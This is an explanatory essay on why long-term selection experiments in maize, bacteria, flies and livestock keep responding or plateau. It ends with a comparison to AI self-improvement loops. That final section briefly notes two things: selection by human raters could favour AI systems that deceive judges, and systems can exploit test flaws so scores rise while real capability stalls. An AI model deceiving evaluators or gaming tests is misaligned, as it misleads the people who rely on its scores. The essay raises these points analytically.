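Researchers disagree about why the high-oil and high-protein maize kept responding after a century of selection with few parents. The main explanations are many uncommon alleles in the founders, new mutations, and variation released by epistasis. Fertilizer also helped the high-protein strain.

Dudley proposed in 1977 that Burr's White contained many genes affecting oil and protein, with the favourable versions at fairly low frequencies. The DNA marker studies support the idea that many genes are involved. For protein, Dudley estimated that 122 genetic factors separated the high and low strains in generation 76, and that the favourable versions had a starting frequency of 37%. As the high strain continued to gain, the estimated number of factors rose to 173 by generation 90, and the estimated starting frequency fell to 24% by generation 100.

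These revisions weaken the support for the explanation. If further progress raises the estimated number of genes and lowers their estimated starting frequency, the calculation can fit almost any response. The calculation also doesn't explain how so many useful versions survived in a small population. The marker studies are more independent evidence, but they found only 41 to 50 regions linked to protein and can't show whether the versions in those regions came from the founders or arose later.

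Walsh argued in 2004 that the maize results could not be explained without mutation. Hill similarly argued that chance alone should have removed most of the founders' variation, so later gains must increasingly have come from mutations. He thought that mutations adding about 0.1% heritability per generation would explain much of the continued response in long experiments. Mutation would also help to explain why genetic variance in the high strains did not change significantly between generations 69 and 98, even though chance should have removed nearly half of it with an N of 22.

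Whether mutation could supply the observed gain depends on V_M, which has not been estimated directly for oil in this maize. With N = 22, i = 1.4 and V_M = 0.001σ², the long-run rate is about 0.06σ per generation. The late ears had a standard deviation of roughly 14 g/kg, so mutation would add about 0.9 g/kg per generation, compared with the 1.6 g/kg observed. If V_M were 0.8%, close to Lynch's average for other maize traits, mutation could have supplied several times the observed gain.

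Both figures assume that V_M grew along with σ², as it roughly would if each mutation changed oil content by a percentage. But on a percentage scale, the founders' variation might have been enough to explain the response without new mutations, as in the earlier test of Robertson's theory. If each mutation adds a fixed number of grams, the founders' variation is not enough, but V_M stays at its early size and mutation adds only about 0.07 to 0.6 g/kg per generation. Mutation probably contributed to the late response, but this calculation does not show that it was the main cause.

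Genetic variation that had almost no effect at the start of selection can later produce a large response because of epistasis, where one gene's effect depends on another gene. Suppose one version of gene A adds 10 g/kg of oil, but only in plants with a particular version of gene B. If 5% of plants have that version of B, the version of A adds an average of only 0.5 g/kg, and selection barely acts on it. If selection raises the share to 95%, the average effect becomes 9.5 g/kg.

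In 2004, Goodnight and, separately, Eitan and Soller suggested that this process helps sustain long responses. In simulations, epistasis prolonged the steady response without speeding it up. Siegel's chickens also provide direct evidence of such interactions. A gene that appeared minor had a major effect when combined with some versions of other genes and no effect with others.

In the maize, the evidence for epistasis comes from crosses between strains. If the effects of genes simply added up, the offspring would be halfway between their parents. Crosses of high-oil with low-oil strains fell below that point, as did crosses of high-protein with low-protein strains. Gene versions for low oil could have masked those for high oil, but then crosses between the high-oil strains and the reversed high-oil strain should not have exceeded the halfway point, and they did. Dudley took the two results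 together as evidence of epistasis, which he considered a potentially important cause of the long response.

Finding epistasis, or interactions between genes, does not prove that it sustained the response. Epistasis can make existing variation more useful, but it can't restore versions of genes that a small population has lost. Hill points out that it also can't explain the response of inbred lines, which start with no hidden variation to release. Their response shows that mutation can produce a response, but it doesn't rule out epistasis in maize, which started with plenty of variation. Mutation and epistasis can also work together, since a new mutation may be more useful in plants that selection has already changed.

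The most direct test would be to check whether the original plants had the useful gene versions found in the late strains, but the lack of seed from before generation 65 makes that difficult.

### Lenski's bacteria

Experiments with bacteria avoid this uncertainty because they can start from a single cell. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain. Half carried a marker that lets researchers tell competitors apart without noticeably affecting growth. The populations started with essentially no standing variation, and the bacteria reproduce by dividing, without exchanging DNA.

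Every day, the researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask with a small amount of glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out. Each flask then holds several hundred million cells. Cells that grow faster in these conditions leave more descendants without anyone choosing the parents, so the trait under selection is fitness itself. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can later revive them to compete against their descendants. They measure relative fitness as the ratio of the two competitors' growth rates in a shared flask.

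Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, analysed the first 50,000 generations. By the end, the bacteria grew about 70% faster than their ancestor in direct competition, and most of the gain had come early. The researchers compared two curves for relative fitness w after t generations:

- a hyperbola, w = 1 + At/(t + B), which levels off at 1 + A;
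- a power law, w = (1 + bt)^c, which keeps rising ever more slowly.

The power law fitted better than the hyperbola. When the researchers fitted both curves to only the earlier data, the power law also predicted later fitness well, while the hyperbola underestimated it.

The exponent c is about 0.1, so late in the experiment, doubling the number of generations raises fitness by only about 7%, and the doubling from 50,000 to 100,000 generations takes about twenty years. Over a few thousand generations, the curve would look flat even though the population was still improving. The good fit does not prove that fitness has no ceiling, because a ceiling well above the bacteria's present fitness would have little effect on the curve so far.

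Lenski and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested the prediction over another 10,000 generations with more than 1,100 new competitions. The power law again fitted the data better than the hyperbola. The populations differed slightly in fitness, partly because some had evolved much higher mutation rates. Good and colleagues (2017), in *The dynamics of molecular evolution over 60,000 generations*, sequenced the frozen samples and found that beneficial mutations were still spreading late in the experiment. Many populations had also split into lineages that coexisted for thousands of generations.

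In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Alejandro Couce and colleagues (2024) examined how the supply of useful mutations had changed during Lenski's experiment. They disrupted genes throughout the genomes of the ancestor and of bacteria from as late as generation 50,000. The proportion of harmful disruptions changed little, but strongly beneficial ones became much rarer. Hill's model assumes a constant supply of useful mutations, but in this experiment the supply changed, though it did not disappear.

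### Why later mutations help less

One reason is that a mutation with a large benefit is more likely to survive while rare and then spreads faster, so the largest available improvements tend to come first and later ones are smaller.

The same mutation can also become less useful as the bacteria improve. For example, two mutations that relieve the same constraint on growth may together increase fitness by less than the sum of their separate benefits. In *Negative epistasis between beneficial mutations in an evolving bacterial population*, Aisha Khan and colleagues (2011) measured the fitness of all 32 combinations of the first five beneficial mutations to become fixed in one of Lenski's populations. Most of the mutations helped less in bacteria that were already fitter, although one showed the opposite pattern. Wiser and colleagues obtained a power law from a model that combined these diminishing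 returns with competition between mutations.

Earlier mutations can also make later ones more useful. After more than 30,000 generations, one population began to grow on citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the start but that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. The population then grew several times as large as before, which researchers extrapolating its earlier fitness curve would not have predicted. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, restarted that population from frozen samples. The ability evolved again in a few cases, but only in bacteria from later generations, which suggests that earlier mutations had made it possible.

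### Competition between beneficial mutations

Bacteria that never exchange DNA also lose many of their beneficial mutations. Suppose two cells in the same flask each acquire a different beneficial mutation. Their descendants compete, and if one lineage takes over, the other's mutation is lost. A cell can have both only if the second mutation occurs in a descendant of the cell that had the first. In larger populations, more beneficial mutations spread at the same time, and more of them are lost this way.

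*The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (Park, Simon and Krug, 2009) reviews how this affects the rate of improvement. An early theory by Crow and Kimura implied that the rate would approach a maximum as the population grew. Later work found that it keeps increasing, but only as fast as the logarithm of population size, roughly.

The logarithm comes from the spread of fitness within the population. Selection works faster when cells differ more in fitness, much as the response in the breeder's equation depends on V_A. A larger population has a wider spread because it is more likely to contain a few cells with several extra beneficial mutations. But each additional mutation makes such cells many times rarer, so each tenfold increase in population widens the spread by only about the same amount.

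Michael Desai and Daniel Fisher (2007), in *Beneficial mutation–selection balance and the effect of linkage on positive selection*, derived an approximate formula for mutations that all have the same benefit s and arise at a rate U per cell per generation. Fitness then grows each generation by a proportion of about

s² × [2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)] / [ln(s/U)]²

Park and colleagues report typical values of s between 0.01 and 0.05 in bacteria, and of U between one in ten million and one in ten thousand. With s = 0.02 and U = 0.00001, the formula gives about 0.008% per generation for a million cells and 0.018% for a billion. A population a thousand times as large therefore adapts only about twice as fast. Under Hill's rule it would adapt a thousand times as fast, although Hill warned against applying the rule to very large populations.

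Under the formula, a higher mutation rate also helps less than one might expect, because many of the extra beneficial mutations are lost in a population where such mutations already compete. This is consistent with the modest fitness advantage of Lenski's populations with much higher mutation rates.

In a sexual population, two useful mutations that arise in different individuals can come together in their descendants, so one need not eliminate the other. This is why Hill could treat mutations as independent and obtain a response proportional to N. Mutations on the same chromosome can still interfere with each other until recombination separates them from their neighbours. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* calculates that this interference becomes important as the number of beneficial mutations reaching fixation approaches one per Morgan every two generations.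 A Morgan is a stretch of chromosome in which recombination occurs once per generation on average.

The mouse genome is about 15 Morgans long, so the threshold for mice would be around seven fixations per generation. At the earlier long-run rate of 0.12σ per generation, mutations that each raise the trait by 0.1σ would fix only about once per generation. Interference should therefore have little effect on new mutations in a line of that size. It matters more in the early generations of selection, when many useful gene variants from the starting population are spreading at once.

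Experiments support the idea that recombination helps most when beneficial mutations compete with each other. In *Recombination speeds adaptation by reducing competition between beneficial mutations*, Tim Cooper (2007) compared *E. coli* that could exchange DNA with *E. coli* that could not. Recombination sped up adaptation about three times as much in populations with a high mutation rate as in those with a low one.

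Michael McDonald, Daniel Rice and Desai (2016), in *Sex speeds adaptation by altering the dynamics of molecular evolution*, found that yeast populations that periodically reproduced sexually adapted faster than asexual ones over about a thousand generations. In the asexual populations, harmful mutations often became fixed because they happened to be in the same cells as beneficial ones. Recombination separated the two, so selection could keep the beneficial mutations and remove the harmful ones.

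## How do side effects of selection halt a response?

New mutations can replace the variation that selection uses up, but a line can stop responding even when it still has plenty of variation, as Roberts's small mice and the running mice did. One common reason is a correlated response, in which selection on one trait changes another that nobody selected. Correlated responses occur mainly because many genes affect several traits.

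Selection often reduces fertility and survival. *Effects of inbreeding and artificial selection on reproductive fitness* describes falling reproductive ability as a general feature of artificial selection in laboratory and domestic species. This decline is expected in theory because artificial selection disturbs a genetic balance in the starting population, but nobody can predict how fast fertility will fall under selection for a given trait.

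### When the best animals leave the fewest offspring

In the earlier worked example, σ is 10 and h² is 0.4. If each pair raises ten offspring, the breeder needs only two of them to replace their parents and so can keep the best 20%. But if genes that increase the first trait reduce a second trait, the number of offspring that survive, the breeder will have fewer candidates as the line improves and must keep a larger share of them.

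| Surviving offspring per pair | Share the breeder must keep | Selection intensity (i) | Gain per generation from the breeder's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 1.40 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 | 80% | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Heritability is 0.4 in every row, so the response fades without any loss of usable variation.

Natural selection can cancel the gain that remains. Suppose pairs now raise 2.5 offspring on average, but half of them have breeding values 5 units above the average for all parents and raise only 1.8. The other half are 5 units below it and raise 3.2. The less fertile pairs then supply 36% of the next generation and the more fertile pairs 64%, which changes the average by

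0.36 × 5 − 0.64 × 5 = −1.4

Keeping the best 80% raises the line's average by 1.4 units, and natural selection lowers it by the same amount. The average stays the same as long as this continues, but it would fall if the breeder stopped selecting.

Fertility has to drop far before side effects halt a response, because natural selection must become as strong as the breeder's selection. The running mice showed no such drop.

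### Yoo's flies

The best-known example of natural selection opposing a breeder comes from the fruit-fly experiment that roughly matched Hill's formula for new mutations. *Long-term selection for a quantitative character in large replicate populations of Drosophila* (Yoo, 1980) describes six lines selected for more bristles on the abdomen. Each line had 50 pairs of parents, chosen from the flies counted as the 20% with the most bristles. Yoo selected the lines for 86 to 89 generations, then kept them for another 32 to 35 generations without selection.

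Rathie and Nicholas (1980), in *Artificial selection with differing population structures*, described the early part of the same experiment. It began as a test of whether splitting a population into small sublines and crossing them every sixth generation would speed up the response. Two of the six lines stayed whole, and the other four went through three rounds of splitting and crossing. By generation 17 the whole lines had gained an average of 7.0 bristles, and the two kinds of divided line had gained 6.7 and 5.7. These differences were not significant, and from then on all six lines were treated the same.

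The response continued for at least 75 generations. On average, the lines gained more than 36 additive genetic standard deviations (σ_A), or 51 times the response in the first generation. The starting flies averaged 8.15 bristles on the segment counted, with a phenotypic standard deviation (σ) of 1.58 and a heritability of 0.20. The total gain was therefore about 25 bristles, or 16σ, which is far more than in the Edinburgh mice but much less than in the high-oil maize.

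The six lines progressed very differently. Most had at least one late burst of faster progress, at an unpredictable time. The differences between lines grew until about generation 25, levelled off, and then grew again as some lines reached a plateau. Yoo concluded that many genes could affect bristle number, but that a smaller set, different in each line, had produced most of the response.

By the end, individual flies in most of the lines varied greatly, and these lines quickly lost much of their gains when selection stopped. Latter's *Selection for a threshold character in Drosophila* reports a similar loss in flies that mated at random in crowded cultures.

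Lethal genes are part of the explanation. A recessive lethal kills any fly that inherits two copies, but a fly with one copy survives. If one copy also adds bristles, the breeder keeps choosing carriers as parents. Researchers tested two of the main chromosomes in all six lines for such genes on three occasions:

- At generations 14 to 16, they found ten lethals at frequencies of about 5% or more. Only one of these turned up again later.
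- At generations 37 to 44, they found ten more, and the five most frequent were still there at generation 79.
- At generation 79, they found 15 that were apparently new, at least four of them well established.

Most of the important later lethals had probably arisen by mutation during the experiment. Mutation also produced changes without this harmful effect. All the flies had started with a version of the scute gene that reduces bristle number and makes counting easier, and the researchers found six cases in which it had reverted to normal.

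Rathie and Nicholas measured the effect of one lethal, which had reached a frequency of 21% in one line by generation 16. Carriers had about 0.6 more bristles than other flies, or 0.4σ. By the approximation used earlier for Robertson's theory, a selection intensity of 1.4 makes a carrier's chance of becoming a parent 1 + s times that of other flies, where s is 1.4 × 0.4, or 0.56. Selection then raises the frequency of the lethal, and the deaths of flies with two copies lower it. The two effects balance when its frequency among the selected parents is

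q = s / (1 + 2s)

or about 26%. Among adult flies before selection the frequency would be 21%, because those with two copies have already died. The exact match with the observed frequency is partly luck, since that estimate has a standard error of 6 percentage points and the line may not yet have reached a balance.

At this balance, about 42% of adult flies are carriers. The gene adds to the variation among them, but continued selection at the same strength can't make it more common. Stronger selection could raise the share of carriers to two-thirds at most, because even if every parent were a carrier, a quarter of their offspring would die and a third of the survivors would lack the gene. Once selection stops, the deaths continue to remove the gene, and the share of carriers falls from 42% to about 14% within ten generations. A line with several such genes would lose a good part of its gain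 in this way.

Lethals are probably only part of the explanation. Some had large effects on bristle number, but not always large enough to explain how common they had become. The lines also kept improving for a long time despite the lethals. A gene that can't become fixed can contribute only so much, but other genes may still extend the response.

### Milk, fertility and legs

Livestock breeders have met the same problem on a much larger scale. According to Hill, the fertility of dairy cows fell by about 1% a year while milk yields were doubling. If that decline compounded, it would remove about a quarter of the original fertility in thirty years. In Britain, cows' breeding values for milk rose while those for several measures of fertility got worse. Cows took longer to return to breeding after calving, needed more inseminations to conceive and went longer between calves.

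Cows bred for higher milk yield also became leaner, which may partly explain their lower fertility. A cow loses weight early in lactation and may not be fertile again until she starts to regain it. A cow bred to put more energy into milk may take longer to reach that point.

Leg health in fast-growing broilers was worsening until breeders began selecting on it, and then it improved. Hill reports that Aviagen, a poultry breeding company, compared three modern lines with the unselected controls it had kept from the same stock since 1972.

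| | 1972 controls | 2005 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at 42 days | 1,216 g | 2,595 g |
| Feed per kilogram of growth, up to 2 kg | 2.23 kg | 1.66 kg |
| Deaths by 42 days | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Birds with good leg health | 68% | 75% |

The modern birds weighed more than twice as much and had slightly better legs. These are a company's figures for its own birds. In the 2001 university trial that supplied the broiler weights given earlier, 3.6% of the modern birds died by 42 days, against 2.1% of the 1957 birds. But modern birds grow much faster, and fewer of them than of the 1957 birds died before reaching a given weight.

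### Selecting on more than one trait

Breeders usually deal with side effects by selecting on an index, a score that adds up several traits with a weight for each:

Index = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂

Here X₁ and X₂ are an animal's measurements and b₁ and b₂ are the weights. How well this works depends on the genetic correlation between the traits, which is −1 if every genetic gain in one comes with a matching loss in the other.

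The next table compares selection on one trait with selection on an index that weights two traits equally. Both traits have a heritability of 0.4, the breeder keeps the best 20%, and the traits are correlated only through their genes. Changes are in phenotypic standard deviations per generation.

| Genetic correlation | First trait, selected alone | Side effect on second trait | Change in each trait, selected on the index |
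|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.56 | 0 | +0.40 |
| −0.5 | +0.56 | −0.28 | +0.22 |
| −0.9 | +0.56 | −0.50 | +0.05 |
| −1 | +0.56 | −0.56 | 0 |

When two traits have a correlation of −0.5, selecting on the first alone substantially worsens the second. Selecting on an index that combines them improves both, though the first improves more slowly. Only a perfect negative correlation makes it impossible to improve both, but at −0.9 progress is so slow that a breeder might mistake it for a plateau.

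The correlation can also change as selection proceeds. Gene versions that improve both traits are the easiest to select and tend to become fixed first. The remaining variation comes increasingly from genes that improve one trait but worsen the other. An index may therefore work well for many generations, then gradually become less effective as a trade-off that was weak at the start grows stronger.

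Selection on an index-like score has worked in pigs. Douhard, Douhard and colleagues (2021), in *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection*, describe sows in which larger litters at birth meant that fewer newborn piglets survived. Breeders selected instead on the number of piglets alive after the early nursing period, and both litter size and survival rose. The number of teats may become the next obstacle, and breeders can then select on that too.

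Dairy breeders later put more emphasis on fertility and health. These traits are harder to improve than milk yield because they are less heritable and often difficult to record, but they do vary genetically. Hill's figures on fertility stop before 2008. Genomic selection should have helped since then, because it helps most with traits of low heritability, but we can't infer from this how much fertility has recovered. In 2021 Douhard and colleagues still thought it unclear whether breeders were giving health, survival and fertility enough weight to offset the damage.

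### Where does the extra energy come from?

A popular explanation for these side effects is that an animal has a limited supply of energy. Energy that goes into milk or muscle is unavailable for maintenance, the work of keeping the body running and in repair. If breeders raise production, maintenance suffers, and health and fertility decline. On this view, the side effects result from how animals work, and breeders could use a better index only to change which traits are harmed.

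The argument depends on a fixed supply of energy. But an animal on plentiful feed can eat more, so production can rise without any cut in maintenance. The energy needed for maintenance may even increase, because a larger gut, liver and heart use more of it.

Douhard and colleagues searched the literature for studies that could separate these possibilities. Most studies estimated maintenance from resting metabolic rate, the energy an animal uses when it is inactive, adjusted for body size. All the animals had as much rich feed as they wanted. If production took energy from maintenance, the more productive animals should have had lower metabolic rates.

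For growth, 10 of 21 comparisons found no difference. The rest pointed both ways:

- in poultry, faster-growing birds had lower maintenance costs in about two thirds of the comparisons;
- in pigs, faster-growing animals had higher costs in all four;
- in mice, most comparisons found no difference;
- in cattle and goats, there was no clear pattern.

In breeding females, the evidence points more firmly to the more productive animals eating more. The paper reports that all six studies found higher maintenance requirements in these animals, but its table lists one study, on quail, as finding no significant difference, so five of six is the safer count. Many of the studies compared breeds rather than lines selected from the same founders, and breeds differ in more than productivity.

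American dairy cows show a similar pattern. Between 1970 and 2014, their milk yield doubled and their feed intake rose by 70%. Cattle can use more than half of their energy for maintenance. If a cow initially put half her energy into milk, doubling her yield without eating more would have left no energy for her own body, so most of the increase must have come from extra feed.

The evidence for the second part of the argument, that cutting maintenance harms health or fertility, is not much stronger. Some breeders have selected animals that need less feed for the same production, which reduces the energy they spend on maintenance. If maintenance protects fertility, these animals should reproduce poorly. In 6 of 11 cases, animals with lower metabolic rates produced fewer or smaller young. But in two pig experiments, sows from the lines that needed less feed had larger litters. Eight tests of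 immune response showed no clear link with maintenance. In all four cases where oxidative stress, a kind of chemical damage to cells, was measured, it was higher in the animals that ate more.

Energy seems to matter when feed is short. Metabolic rates fell in mice selected for growth on restricted rations, as the argument predicts. On well-supplied farms, side effects may have other causes. For instance, poultry given antibiotics and kept away from disease can lose some of their immunity because natural selection no longer maintains it.

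Most of the survey's measurements came from young adults, and farmers commonly slaughter dairy cattle, pigs, sheep and goats before they reach 30% of their possible lifespan. If high production early in life makes animals age faster, few of these studies could have detected it.

### A hard limit or a narrow score?

The evidence from the sows and the broilers' legs suggests that breeders caused many of these problems by selecting on too few traits. Once they added the neglected trait to the score, that trait improved and production kept rising, which would have been impossible if the two had been in complete conflict.

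But the improvement may have reduced production somewhat. When breeders selected chickens against a leg-bone disorder and against high blood pressure in the lungs, both became less common, but growth slowed. The Aviagen comparison can't show how large any such reduction was, because nobody knows how heavy the 2005 birds would have been if breeders had ignored their legs. New problems also keep appearing, such as abnormalities in breast meat, which have become more common in fast-growing chickens.

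Some limits are physical. On a normal 24-hour cycle of light and dark, a hen can't lay more than one egg a day. The 1950 line of hens described earlier laid about 57 eggs per 100 hens a day, and the 1993 flock laid about 73. Breeders could therefore raise the 1993 rate by at most 36% or so, however much genetic variation the hens had. They could still select for heavier eggs.

Time may limit cows as well. High-yielding cows spend more of the day eating and less of it lying down, and they can give up only so much rest. The genetic conflict between milk yield and fertility, measured by the interval between calvings, is strongest in the most favourable conditions. If a shortage of feed caused this conflict, it should be weakest in the best-fed herds. Douhard and colleagues suggest that these cows may be nearing a limit on how fast their bodies can process energy.

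Some researchers suspect that selection for faster growth in commercial broilers is reaching a plateau because the birds can't eat any more in a day. The mechanism that limits their intake is unknown. Earlier proposals that the gut or other organs couldn't keep up have found little support, since these organs have mostly grown along with the demand.

The present evidence suggests that selecting on a narrow score explains much of the damage that breeders have repaired. Limits of time and anatomy are a more plausible explanation where production is already extreme. A selection index can't remove these limits, but it can keep breeders from pushing one trait so far that the animals can no longer reproduce.

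## How closely does AI self-improvement resemble a breeding programme?

The breeder's equation can describe any process that generates candidates, scores them and builds on the best. Each term in its second form, gain per year = iρσ_A / L, has a rough counterpart in AI development, as do the quantities that determine how long a response lasts.

| Breeding | AI development |
|---|---|
| Variation among candidates (σ_A) | Real differences between proposed changes |
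| Selection criterion | Score on a set of tests |
| Accuracy (ρ) | Correlation between that score and real capability |
| Selection intensity (i) | How far the chosen change outscores the average proposal |
| Mutation (V_M) | New ideas |
| Effective population size (N) | Number of separate approaches that developers keep alive |
| Generation interval (L) | Time needed to train and test a new version |

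*The Breeder's Equation and Selection Response* points out that the terms multiply, so a gain in one can outweigh a loss in another. Suppose testing changes on small models cuts a laboratory's time per round to a tenth but lowers accuracy from 0.9 to 0.3. The laboratory would still make about three times as much progress per month, at least at first. Dairy breeders made a similar trade when they stopped waiting for a bull's daughters to produce milk.

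*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the breeder's equation directly to AI. In the experiments, language models wrote four new versions of their own instructions at a time, and the highest-scoring rewrite replaced the current version if it scored better. The measured differences between rewrites were partly real and partly luck, and the real share corresponds to heritability. With only 16 test questions, the highest-scoring rewrite's true advantage over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. When breeders select animals on their own measurements, the accuracy of selection (ρ) is the square root of heritability, which here gives roughly 0.1 to 0.7. Hu and Tang make no claims about recursive self-improvement.

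*From AGI to ASI* (2026) matches three routes to recursive improvement (better designs, better data and cooperation between AI systems) with processes in human evolution. Some designers of genetic algorithms, programs that select and recombine candidate solutions, took the ideas of heritability and response to selection from animal breeding. But no one appears to have published an attempt to fit data from breeding experiments to AI progress.

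### Where the comparison fails

Mutations arise regardless of what a breeder wants, whereas researchers and AI systems propose changes they expect to help. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a sceptical essay, accepts that intelligence can plan ahead, borrow solutions and get past intermediate steps that would each be a setback. But it argues that nobody can plan to discover something they don't know exists, so intelligence relies on luck for real novelty, as evolution does. One of its examples was that no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone, but a program has since done so.

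Even when changes are deliberate, most can fail to help. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version. *CoEvoBench* (2026) found that the first candidate usually brought most of the gain. Proposing changes deliberately makes a plateau from lack of variation less likely, but only while good ideas can still be found.

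Improvements are also much easier to copy in AI. A useful mutation may take many generations to spread, but developers can put an improvement into every later version and store the old versions indefinitely. Chance losses, which helped to stop progress in the small lines of mice, should therefore rarely cause plateaus in AI.

In the model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), each program designs its successors, and people give more computing power to programs with higher "fitness". Average fitness can fall indefinitely, because a program may design successors worse than itself. But if fitness has an upper bound and every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving an exact copy that will only ever copy itself, average fitness approaches the highest level that any line of programs can reach. The theorem doesn't establish how high that level is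 or how long the programs take to approach it.

Easy copying can also reduce variety. If every developer adopts the same design, few separate approaches remain, much as millions of Holsteins have an effective population size of only about 25. Developers may then abandon an approach that starts slowly, even if it would eventually have done better. They can return to it later, whereas a closed herd can't recover a lost gene variant, so the constraint becomes the money and attention available for unfashionable approaches rather than lost variation.

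Developers can also combine distant lines more freely than breeders can. Crossing restarted progress in Roberts's large mice, but only after a delay, which was probably due to gene linkage. A developer can take a training method from one system and data from another without taking the rest of either. The parts may still work badly together, as genes can under epistasis, so each combination needs testing. Even so, easier combination should make lasting plateaus less likely. Harris's model does not include this kind of merging.

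The largest difference is that an improved AI system may help make further improvements, whereas maize with more oil can't help breeders select the next generation. An AI system that becomes better at research may propose better changes, design more accurate tests and run them faster, which would raise σ_A and ρ and shorten L at the same time. The nearest equivalent in breeding is genomic selection, which sped up progress in dairy cattle, but people invented it, and it didn't result from improvements in the cattle.

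In AI self-improvement, an improved system can help find further improvements. No selection experiment contains this feedback, so none can show whether it would prevent a plateau. The feedback weakens the case for an early plateau if systems get better at finding improvements faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Otherwise progress will still slow.

Unlike a closed herd's founding variation, computing power can also grow. Developers can use the extra power to test more candidates, though each increase helps less. If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, the best of four candidates averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 averages 1.77 and the best of 64 about 2.3. Developers can also run longer tests or pursue more approaches at once. A plateau caused by too little computing power would resemble the underfed quail's pause, which ended when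 their feed improved. Further growth in computing power then depends on the supply of chips, electricity and money.

Unreliable measurement makes plateaus more likely in AI than in a breeding programme. A laboratory scale weighs the hundredth generation of mice as accurately as the first, but an AI system can get better at a test without getting better at the work the test represents, so real progress can stop while the score keeps rising. In Hu and Tang's main study, loops that kept reusing the same 16 questions ended with scores 13 to 20 percentage points above their accuracy on fresh questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

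Harris adds that if deceiving human judges raises a system's rating, selection will favour deception along with capability. Automated tests would remove that pressure, though systems could still exploit flaws in the tests. Developers can add tests for qualities the score does not measure, much as breeders added leg health and fertility to their indexes.

### How much information can selection carry?

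Another way to compare a breeder with a designer is to ask how much information each can put into the next generation. In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, Watkins imagines a geneticist in prison who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She selects flies for many generations, then releases them, and a colleague outside catches one and reads its DNA. The longest message she can reliably send is the capacity of selection as a communication channel.

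Early estimates of how fast selection could add information were very low. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates Worden's 1995 result that the limit for any part of an organism is typically a small fraction of a bit per generation, where a bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) reasoned that if two parents have 16 offspring and only two survive, selection keeps one in eight and so supplies log₂ 8, or 3 bits. He estimated the figure for mammals at about one bit per generation for the whole population.

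Yudkowsky also estimated how much information a population could maintain against harmful mutations, but his simulation did not match the estimate. When Wei Dai rewrote the program, the amount scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Watkins derived the same relationship for large sexual populations with long genomes. Halving the mutation rate quadruples the information these populations can maintain, but only about doubles it in asexual populations.

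The simple count also underestimates how much information a breeder can convey in one round. By that count, keeping the best 20 of 100 animals supplies log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. But the breeder is choosing one of about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of 20, and that choice can convey up to about 69 bits. Much of this information never reaches later generations, because each parent passes on a random half of its genes.

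*Selection As Noisy Channel* treats selection as a signal and chance changes in gene frequencies as noise. If V is the variance of the logarithm of fitness, one generation can transmit at most about

½ log₂(1 + NV) bits

For N = 100 and V = 0.1, the formula gives 1.7 bits. It treats the population as a single channel. If 1,000 independent genes share the same variation equally, each acts as its own channel with a variance of V/1,000, and their capacities add up to 7.2 bits. As the number of genes increases, the total approaches NV/(2 ln 2), which is proportional to population size.

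This agrees with a more general result in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022), which proved that the information gained per generation cannot exceed the population size multiplied by a measure of variation in fitness, or twice that if selection acts on both parents. Earlier limits were too strict because they left out chance. Much of the effect of very strong selection is on how quickly a version of a gene spreads, although only its eventual fate matters. Weak selection on many genes is far more efficient. In a simulation with 40 individuals and 1,000 genes, selection maintained only 0.088 bits per gene but 88 bits in total.

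The same kind of limit applies to an AI loop that learns only by choosing among candidates. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that picking one of eight finished training runs conveys at most three bits of information. Hu and Tang's loops chose one of four rewrites or none, so each round conveyed at most 2.3 bits. Twenty rounds would convey at most 46 bits, about as much as six letters of plain text. Even a few bits can raise the score a lot if the chosen candidate is much better than the others.

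The capacity of selection doesn't limit a designer who can work out what to change, because a designer has other sources of information. Watkins's prisoner isn't allowed to edit the flies' DNA. If she were, she could write a long message in a single generation. In Hu and Tang's loops, the model that wrote the new instructions was also given four failed answers each round and could draw on everything it had learned in training.

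Designers need experiments when they can't work out in advance what will succeed, and some scores give them very little information. According to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), k pass/fail attempts at a problem yield at most k bits of useful information. A worked solution contains far more, though only some of it is relevant. A mark for the final outcome also doesn't show which step went wrong. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) describes feedback on individual steps as a way to recover that information.

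A coarse score can cause a plateau by itself. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained to draw a box around an object in a picture. One model was scored on the exact overlap between its box and the correct one, and others only on whether the overlap exceeded 50% or 75%. All did about equally well when a 50% overlap counted as success. By stricter standards, the pass/fail models levelled off and more attempts didn't help, while the model with the exact score kept improving. Similarly, a breeder who recorded only whether each mouse weighed more than 30 g couldn't select for heavier mice once they all did. A designer in this position is limited by how much information each test provides rather than by the number of generations.

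### The argument from headroom

The success of breeding suggests that AI may have a great deal of room to improve. The argument has three premises:

1. Selection moved some traits far beyond anything in the starting population. The high-oil maize ended about 43 standard deviations above its founders.
2. This was possible because the founders carried many useful gene versions that no single plant combined. By the √(2n) rule, the best combination of many genes lies far above the average.
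3. AI systems also depend on many separate design choices, and no existing system combines the best of them all.

If so, the ability of today's best systems says little about the maximum.

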